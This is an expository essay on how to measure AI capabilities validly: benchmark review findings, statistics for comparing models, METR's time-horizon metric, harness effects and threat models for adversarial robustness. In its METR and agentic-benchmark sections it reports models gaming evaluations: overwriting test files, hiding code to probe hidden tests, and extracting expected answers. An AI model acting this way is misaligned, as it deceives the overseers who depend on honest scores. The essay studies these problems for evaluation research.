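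One reviewer answered the same set of questions about each paper, and a second reviewer independently answered them for a random 46 papers. On average, the two gave the same answer 68% of the time. They agreed on 80% of papers about whether the paper compared models with people, but on only 54% about whether it defined what it measured. Two reviewers guessing at random between yes and no would agree half the time. Bean and colleagues correct for this with a coefficient that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The coefficient was (0.537 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.07, for whether the paper defined what it measured, and 0.12 for how the benchmark's creators sampled its items.

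The review's percentages on definitions and sampling are therefore rough. Two experts who read the same paper often disagreed about whether it contained a definition, which is a fault of the papers as well as of the coding.

### What the papers left out

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured. About half of those definitions concerned contested concepts. To measure a contested concept such as harmlessness, researchers have to choose one meaning and tell readers which. In 61.2% of cases the concept also had several parts. "Agentic capabilities", for example, can include recognising what a user intends and producing output in a fixed structure, and a single score doesn't show which of these a model lacks.

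Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the test. One constructed task tests "theory of mind" by asking what the characters in a fictional conversation believe.

Convenience sampling means taking items because they are easy to get. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues say 27.0% of benchmarks use it, but their results section says 12.3% use it exclusively and "another 27.0%" use it partly, which would add up to 39.3%. Even 27.0% is more than the 17.1% of benchmarks that drew any of their items at random. Bean and colleagues illustrate the harm with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

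The most common metric was exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the answer key. At least 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for some items. About a fifth also required a special output format, so a correct answer in the wrong format could be marked wrong. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

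The reviewers judged about 96% of the papers' claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions, so crude overclaiming seems rare. But a vague definition makes that standard easy to meet, since almost any claim will fit it.

### The checklist applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings, for benchmark creators to use while still choosing tasks and metrics. They tried it on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems from 2021. The table follows their assessment and adds how each gap affects a claim based on the score.

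| Checklist heading | What GSM8K's creators decided | Effect of the gap on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Multi-step mathematical reasoning; the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logic | A low score may mean poor reading or poor logic |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Their own model had a calculator, but the benchmark does not include one | Two laboratories' scores may differ because only one allowed a calculator |
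| Construct a representative dataset | Writers worked from varied prompts and other people checked the problems; no rewordings | The score does not show whether a model would solve the same problem in other words |
| Acknowledge limits of reused data | They wrote all the problems from scratch | No gap |
| Prepare for contamination | No private problems, and no marker text by which companies could find and remove the benchmark from training data | A high score may come from memory |
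| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample; several runs with standard deviations | No gap |
| Analyse errors | No analysis | Nobody can tell from the score which skill to improve |
| Justify construct validity | They explained the advantages over older mathematics sets, but not the link to logical reasoning in general | The score supports "solves school problems" better than "reasons logically" |

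If a company reports that its model scored 90% on GSM8K and the answer key is right, the model solved 90% of those problems. To claim that the model can solve grade-school math problems in general, the company also needs representative sampling and some protection against memorization. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because their training data contained the original problems. To claim that the model can reason, the company would have to show that success at school mathematics carries over to other kinds of reasoning, which GSM8K's creators did not do.

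Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid for its narrow purpose. They accept that benchmark creators will sometimes have to skip a checklist item, and ask creators to publish their answers with a reason for each omission. The checklist draws on measurement theory and expert judgement, but they did not test whether benchmarks that satisfy more of it better predict real-world performance.

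### When 85% does not clearly beat 82%

Only about one paper in six reported any uncertainty, and a simple case shows why that matters. Suppose one model answers 82% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 85%. A single answer is right with probability *p* and has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the models' answers are independent of each other, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) ≈ 0.023,

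or about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −1.6 to +7.6 points. It includes zero, so the gap is within the noise. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

But the models answered the same questions, and models tend to fail on the same hard ones. The gap of 15 questions comes entirely from questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If *b* is the number that only the better model solved and *c* the number that only the weaker one solved, the standard error for *n* questions is

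√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

The same two scores can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence of a difference.

| Solved only by the 85% model | Solved only by the 82% model | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 61 | 2.3 points | −1.6 to 7.6 |
| 45 | 30 | 1.7 points | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.2 points | 0.7 to 5.3 |

The first row is roughly what independent answers would produce. In the last row, the models agree on 93% of the questions and the gap is statistically significant. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two totals, so a research plan should require the team to save the result for every question.

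Pairing also affects how many questions the team needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 2,400 questions if the models' answers are independent, but only about 600 if the models disagree on 7% of the questions.

### These questions, or questions like them

All these standard errors treat the 500 questions as a random draw from a larger class, but sometimes a researcher only wants to know how models perform on those 500. *New Report* (2026), in which the US standards agency NIST introduces its publication NIST AI 800-3, gives the two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider class of similar questions.

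If both models in the example always give the same answer to the same question, then 82% and 85% are exact measurements of benchmark accuracy. The second model is better on these 500 questions, with no sampling error. Its lead in generalized accuracy remains uncertain, because the first model might have scored higher on another 500 questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

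Most models do vary their answers, and asking each question several times reduces the error from that source. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variance of a model's generalized accuracy is roughly

(variance between questions + variance within a question/*k*)/*n*.

For benchmark accuracy, the first term disappears. If a model always solves 83% of the questions and always fails the rest, its developers learn nothing more about generalized accuracy by repeating questions, and they need new ones. If the model instead has an 83% chance of solving each question, repeating a question is as informative as asking a new one. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument is valid. Their results on the table problems varied less between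 attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the argument task.

NIST also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks and got narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than with a simple average, but the regression requires more assumptions. It can also help identify odd questions. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulty for language models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Models and people may find different questions hard, or the writers' labels may be wrong.

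None of this corrects for a convenience sample. Generalized accuracy is calculated on the assumption that the benchmark's questions resemble a random draw from the wider class, and a team cannot check that assumption if it never defined the class. With AIME problems, the confidence interval would apply only to competition problems with convenient numbers, no matter how many problems the team used.

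### Measuring validity from correlations

Psychologists cannot observe personality directly either, and one of their methods is to compare tests. By the same method, two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and each should agree less with a benchmark of history trivia (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks agreed equally with one another, there would be little reason to say any of them measured mathematics in particular.

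Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the review's two lead authors, applied this idea to 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The standard tool is a latent factor model,

**x** = **Lf** + **e**,

where **x** holds a model's scores, **f** its unobserved abilities, **L** the weight of each ability in each task, and **e** the errors peculiar to single tasks. Only **x** is known, and a computer searches for the abilities and weights that best reproduce the correlations between tasks.

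One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it was related to model size. Kearns concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken size for a general ability, and proposed a statistical model in which abilities depend on size. It fitted the data slightly worse but did better on two measures that weigh fit against complexity.

Kearns's own figures cast doubt on the idea that the general factor is only a proxy for model size. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor. After Kearns removed its effect from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of what the tasks have in common comes from something else. That could be a real general ability, but it could also be better training data, skill at multiple-choice questions or shared contamination. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, and a fault that affects every task can make their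 scores correlate just as a general ability would.

Kearns also tested whether the new abilities could predict scores on a task that the model had not seen. The new method's average squared error on the best-performing models, whose scores Kearns had held back, was 1.156, against 1.473 for the leading alternative. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a significance test that treated the two sets of errors as unrelated gave a p-value of 0.637. Because both methods predicted the same tasks, the published errors can be paired by task, as with the 500 questions, which lowers the p-value to about 0.18. That is still not significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of the total improvement. Kearns's claim that the method generalizes better is therefore unproven.

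The approach also assumes that the leaderboard's entries are separate models, as people in a psychology study are separate people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and noted that many were modified copies of a few originals. A sample of 4,395 entries therefore contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. The paper also compared six possible structures of abilities and found that some questions remained correlated under all of them, although a factor model assumes that the abilities explain every correlation. Overlapping questions can produce this pattern, and they make a benchmark look more reliable than it is.

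Correlations can show that a benchmark has failed, for instance when a mathematics test correlates no more strongly with other mathematics tests than with trivia tests. They are much weaker evidence that a benchmark works, because they don't show what the tests have in common. Researchers still have to define the ability they want to measure and examine the questions.

### A checklist for agents

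Benchmarks for agents, which act through software tools over many steps, are harder to get right because their creators have to build an environment and write a program that recognises success in it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 such benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main parts cover task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. A third part covers reporting.

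Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven and in reporting in all ten. The developers of eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their benchmark's design. Zhu and colleagues chose the ten partly for their popularity, so the rates may not hold for other benchmarks. Faults can also be small; those in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, inflated scores by at most 5.2%.

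Other faults made scores too high or too low. In the airline section of τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program counts these as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, beating one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any work by overwriting the test files. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, and the leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low.

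The checklist helped most on CVE-Bench, a benchmark then still under development that tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. One of its attacks makes a database pause, and the scoring program accepted any query that contained the pause command, even if the command never ran. Fixing this and one other fault lowered CVE-Bench's overestimate by 33 percentage points.

A research plan could include several of these checks with almost no extra work. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the τ-bench problem before release. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a newer benchmark of scientific machine learning tasks, shows the checklist in use. Its creators ran a pilot, closed the shortcuts it revealed, and named the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the benchmark's main gap. Two thirds of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues also lacked a human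 comparison.

### Can a loosely defined benchmark still rank models?

A developer might reply that none of this matters much in practice. A team that wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's needs a score that rises when models improve, and can get one without defining "reasoning". GSM8K supports this view. Although the benchmark has gaps, other researchers classified the errors that models made on it and used the results to improve later models.

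Rankings can also hold up when benchmarks are flawed. Kearns cites two earlier studies in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 and 0.73, so a model that leads on one usually does well on others. When Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Hardy and colleagues found that the relation between model size and the general factor was consistent across different kinds of models, with a reliability of 0.97, compared with only 0.53 for raw scores. Pooling many benchmarks evidently gives much more consistent results than using any one of them.

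On τ-bench, though, the ranking itself was wrong, since the agent that did nothing came out ahead. Hardy and colleagues found that who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to ranking, more than the model's architecture did. Rankings are even harder to interpret when scores are close. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could barely separate the best models for this reason.

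The reply holds for large gaps between models on benchmarks whose scoring works. It is weaker for gaps of a few points, and it does not help a buyer who needs a particular skill. When benchmarks correlate highly, each one mostly reflects what they all share. This makes rankings robust, but it also means that a mathematics score may reflect little about a model's mathematical ability beyond its general standing. Hardy and colleagues also found that, as models grew, they could improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. A team that relies on a single loosely defined score could therefore miss that its model is getting worse at something the team cares about, because the score is still rising.

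## How scoring rules change METR's time horizon

An accuracy of 85% means little to anyone who doesn't know the questions, so METR proposed a more familiar unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But METR has to make many decisions to turn more than a thousand passes and failures into a number of hours, and some of these decisions can change the result several-fold.

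### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with a suite of self-contained tasks whose results a program can check. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, says that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

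The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*. A computer chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

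*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results for that model on the original, smaller suite: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If both figures come from one curve, the slope is

*β* = ln 4/ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

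For a two-hour task, the odds of success are (289/120)^0.585 ≈ 1.67, or a 63% chance. The same curve predicts the chance of success for a task of any length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by only a third. A model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes instead of 27, so models that share a 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

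A 63% prediction for two-hour tasks is an average, so a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own, and models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. In METR's January 2026 note on the metric's limitations, one of its main authors complains that many readers also overstate the metric's precision.

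### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

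METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a ten-hour task eight times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats five times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards those attempts and 88% if cheating counts as success. If this happens on many of the longest tasks, discarding the cheating attempts or counting them as successes leaves few failures on those tasks, which raises the estimated time horizon.

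Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how often a model can get past the scoring program, which is not the ability METR wants to measure. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts will make it look too capable. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

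METR said its "standard methodology" counts cheating as failure. According to its measurements page, whose update log ended in May 2026, programs and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling any new scores. The page does not specify what score a cheating run should get. METR seems to have used the rule before it tested Sol. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that in METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, the horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with the exploits counted. Sol's 11.3 hours is therefore the result most likely to have been planned in advance, but outsiders could have confirmed this if METR had published the rule.

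The choice of scoring rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of 2.3 and Sol's by a factor of at least 24. METR did not consider any of Sol's three figures robust, because they depended heavily on how much cheating METR detected and how it treated those attempts. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. Two of the figures are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable, and even the lowest has an interval that extends to 40 hours.

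METR is an independent evaluator, but because its planned metric had failed, it had to rely more on OpenAI's own numbers to judge how dangerous Sol was. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

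### A mistake and some reasonable alternatives

The method of fitting the curve can change the horizon even when a model does not cheat. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program subtracted a penalty proportional to *β*² from each curve's goodness-of-fit score, which favoured shallow slopes. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to stop a curve from following noise, but METR considered its use here a mistake. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had less effect on earlier models, so the mistake had also made progress look slightly faster than it was.

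The March post then tried alternatives that were not mistakes, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. One test changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's performance. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the longer tasks predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short one. Real models occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which in this case had added about three hours to the horizon.

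Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The post compared the curves by fitting each one with a family of similar tasks left out, then predicting the model's results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model made the best predictions, so METR's practice of estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

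METR could also have left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, since models may have seen them in training. That would have changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it would have cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from five tasks from RE-Bench, a machine learning benchmark. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorization. The improvement may well be real, but a few tasks can still change a model's measured horizon substantially.

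Errors in the human times also affect the horizon. The post estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the long end, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated. To estimate the effect, the author added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is rough, and the true reduction in the best models' horizons could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

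| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | About 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie within the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. That is weak reassurance, because the interval's upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon rather than scattering evenly around METR's value. METR had chosen the logistic curve by March 2025, before Opus 4.6 existed, so it can't have picked the curve to favor this model. An analyst who chose after seeing the results could have defended any value from 5 to 12 hours.

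### Too few long tasks

METR's wide intervals mostly reflect a shortage of tasks. According to METR's January 2026 announcement of the enlarged suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, up from 14 of 170 in the original suite. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and none of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. Enlarging the suite still lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

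Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to locate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on its ability. METR had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report.

Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR's description partly supports him, since most of these people attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because a professional who already knew the project would work faster. But it averages only successful attempts, so the average will be too short if slower people tend to give up.

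Even accurate timings of humans may not be the right measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm outside that range. Equal steps on a chart of time horizons therefore do not necessarily represent equal progress. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did.

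### The same model in two harnesses

The choice of harness can also change a result on this scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

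The foundation uses the standard harness to compare Astra with other companies' models because that harness treats all of them alike. A company that wants to know what Astra can achieve with good supporting software would learn more from the 99.9% score. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only with the second harness. A research plan that names the benchmark but not the harness leaves room for a 37-point difference in the score.

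METR chooses its harness, the software around the model, on a small development set of tasks before it runs the main test set, which keeps the harness from being tuned to the test tasks. But METR does not use the same harness for every model, so a difference between two models' time horizons may partly come from their harnesses.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had earlier disputed whether a metric could make a sudden breakthrough appear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Such jumps would make dangerous abilities hard to predict.

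Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric produced many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) and exact matching requires all ten to be right. If each token is right independently with probability *q*, the answer is right with probability *q*^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
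|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the exact-match score from 35% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models on arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. Exact matching is still a valid way to score arithmetic, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Users can see from it when a model becomes useful, but it is a poor guide to whether something changed abruptly inside the model.

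Later work supported only part of this argument, finding that the choice of metric can create a jump in performance but does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved, even under metrics that gave partial credit.

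Time horizons behave similarly, because METR also counts only complete success. If a task consists of independent steps that must all go right, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. This calculation is simplified, since real models can notice and correct their mistakes, but it shows how an improvement of less than one percentage point per step could produce a tenfold rise in the horizon.

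### Revising the metric while models change

METR has a reasonable defence for changing its method as it goes. In 2025 no model could do a full day's work, so long tasks would have cost a lot and revealed little. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR also publishes its analysis code and a dated list of updates, and it keeps results from the old and new suites separate. Keeping the regularisation mistake because it was in the original plan would have left the results wrong.

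The suite changed again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgement. In one of these tasks, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

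The new tasks address a weakness, because progress on work that a program can check may not carry over to other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated from company data that models reach 80% success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These lengths are 41 and 33 times shorter than the horizons he projected from METR's chart, though both sides of the comparison contain his own adjustments or extrapolations. The choice of people used to time the tasks may also explain some of the gap, but not all of it, since he notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses.

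Scoring is also a problem for open-ended tasks. When staff decide whether an evaluation is useful, the result depends on who judges it, what standard they use and whether they know a model wrote it. METR could plan for this as it did in its SWE-bench study, by not telling reviewers which work is a model's and by including human work for comparison.

METR could also have settled much of the older method in advance. It could have published a rule for cheating attempts and named its headline estimate without knowing how Sol would behave. It could then report the other two estimates with every result to show how much the rule matters. A plan could also require METR to fix any bug a model exploited and repeat the run, which would replace the missing data instead of guessing at it. Repeating long runs is expensive, but METR could limit this to the few long tasks that most affect the horizon.

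The upper limit of the scale depends on the tasks, so METR could have set it before testing any model. Instead, it announced on 8 May 2026, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's publication policy also lets it choose which horizons to publish. It does not test every model, and it publishes a public model's horizon once it has an estimate that it "can stand behind". If the estimates that METR trusts least are also the highest, the chart will show too little of the recent progress. A rule to publish every completed evaluation, with "at least 16 hours" for any estimate above that limit, would avoid this without requiring METR to vouch for a more precise number.

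## Stating what an attacker can do in robustness experiments

An attacker can change tactics in response to a new defence, whereas METR's tasks stay the same for every model. A team testing a defence therefore has to decide beforehand what the attacker may do. In the invented chatbot study, allowing ten rewordings of each request reversed the conclusion about the new training. Researchers learned to write such decisions down while working on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a class such as "cat" or "truck".

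### How small changes fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could make a leading classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly, using small pixel changes that people typically did not notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the later focus on small changes partly to that result.

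Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an input can mislead neural networks because the networks respond in a largely linear way, so many small changes add up. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes using a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), where each value is between 0 and 1 and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction changes the sum by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change it by about 0.017, so an experimenter who tried only random noise would almost certainly miss the weakness.

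Adversarial tests are useful even when nobody is attacking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search might find it quickly.

### The parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a classifier is robust is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. If the attacker has no limits, for example, the claim is trivially false because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck.

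The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier, so a defence that withstands them also withstands targeted ones. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. For example, the maker of a virus scanner worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about an attacker who gets a harmless program blocked.

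An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Defenders may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if they can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from the system's outputs. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

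There is usually a limit on how far the attacker may change each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the most common limit is 8 steps up or down, written as 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Finally, the attacker has limited computing time and, with black-box access, a limited number of queries to the model. A limit on queries can be realistic, since a company can block a user who sends millions of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object to artificial limits on computing time in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They do not consider one defence more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about 8/255.

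### Robust accuracy under a bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. For *n* images **x**ᵢ with true labels *y*ᵢ, a classifier *f* and a bound *ε*, it is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ min 1[*f*(**x**ᵢ + **δ**) = *y*ᵢ],

where the minimum runs over every change **δ** that moves no pixel value by more than *ε*. The bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so a single harmful change is enough to lose the image.

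Nobody can compute this directly for a typical network. With 8 steps up or down, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which gives a number of possible images with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers search for a harmful change instead, most often with projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

**x** ← clip(**x** + *α* sign(∇*L*)).

The loss *L* is high when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient ∇*L* shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the attack moves every value a small distance *α* in that direction. "Clip" moves any value that has gone past the bound back to the bound.

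If the search finds a harmful change, the classifier has failed on that image, but such a change may exist even when the search does not find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a poor attack makes a defence look better than it is.

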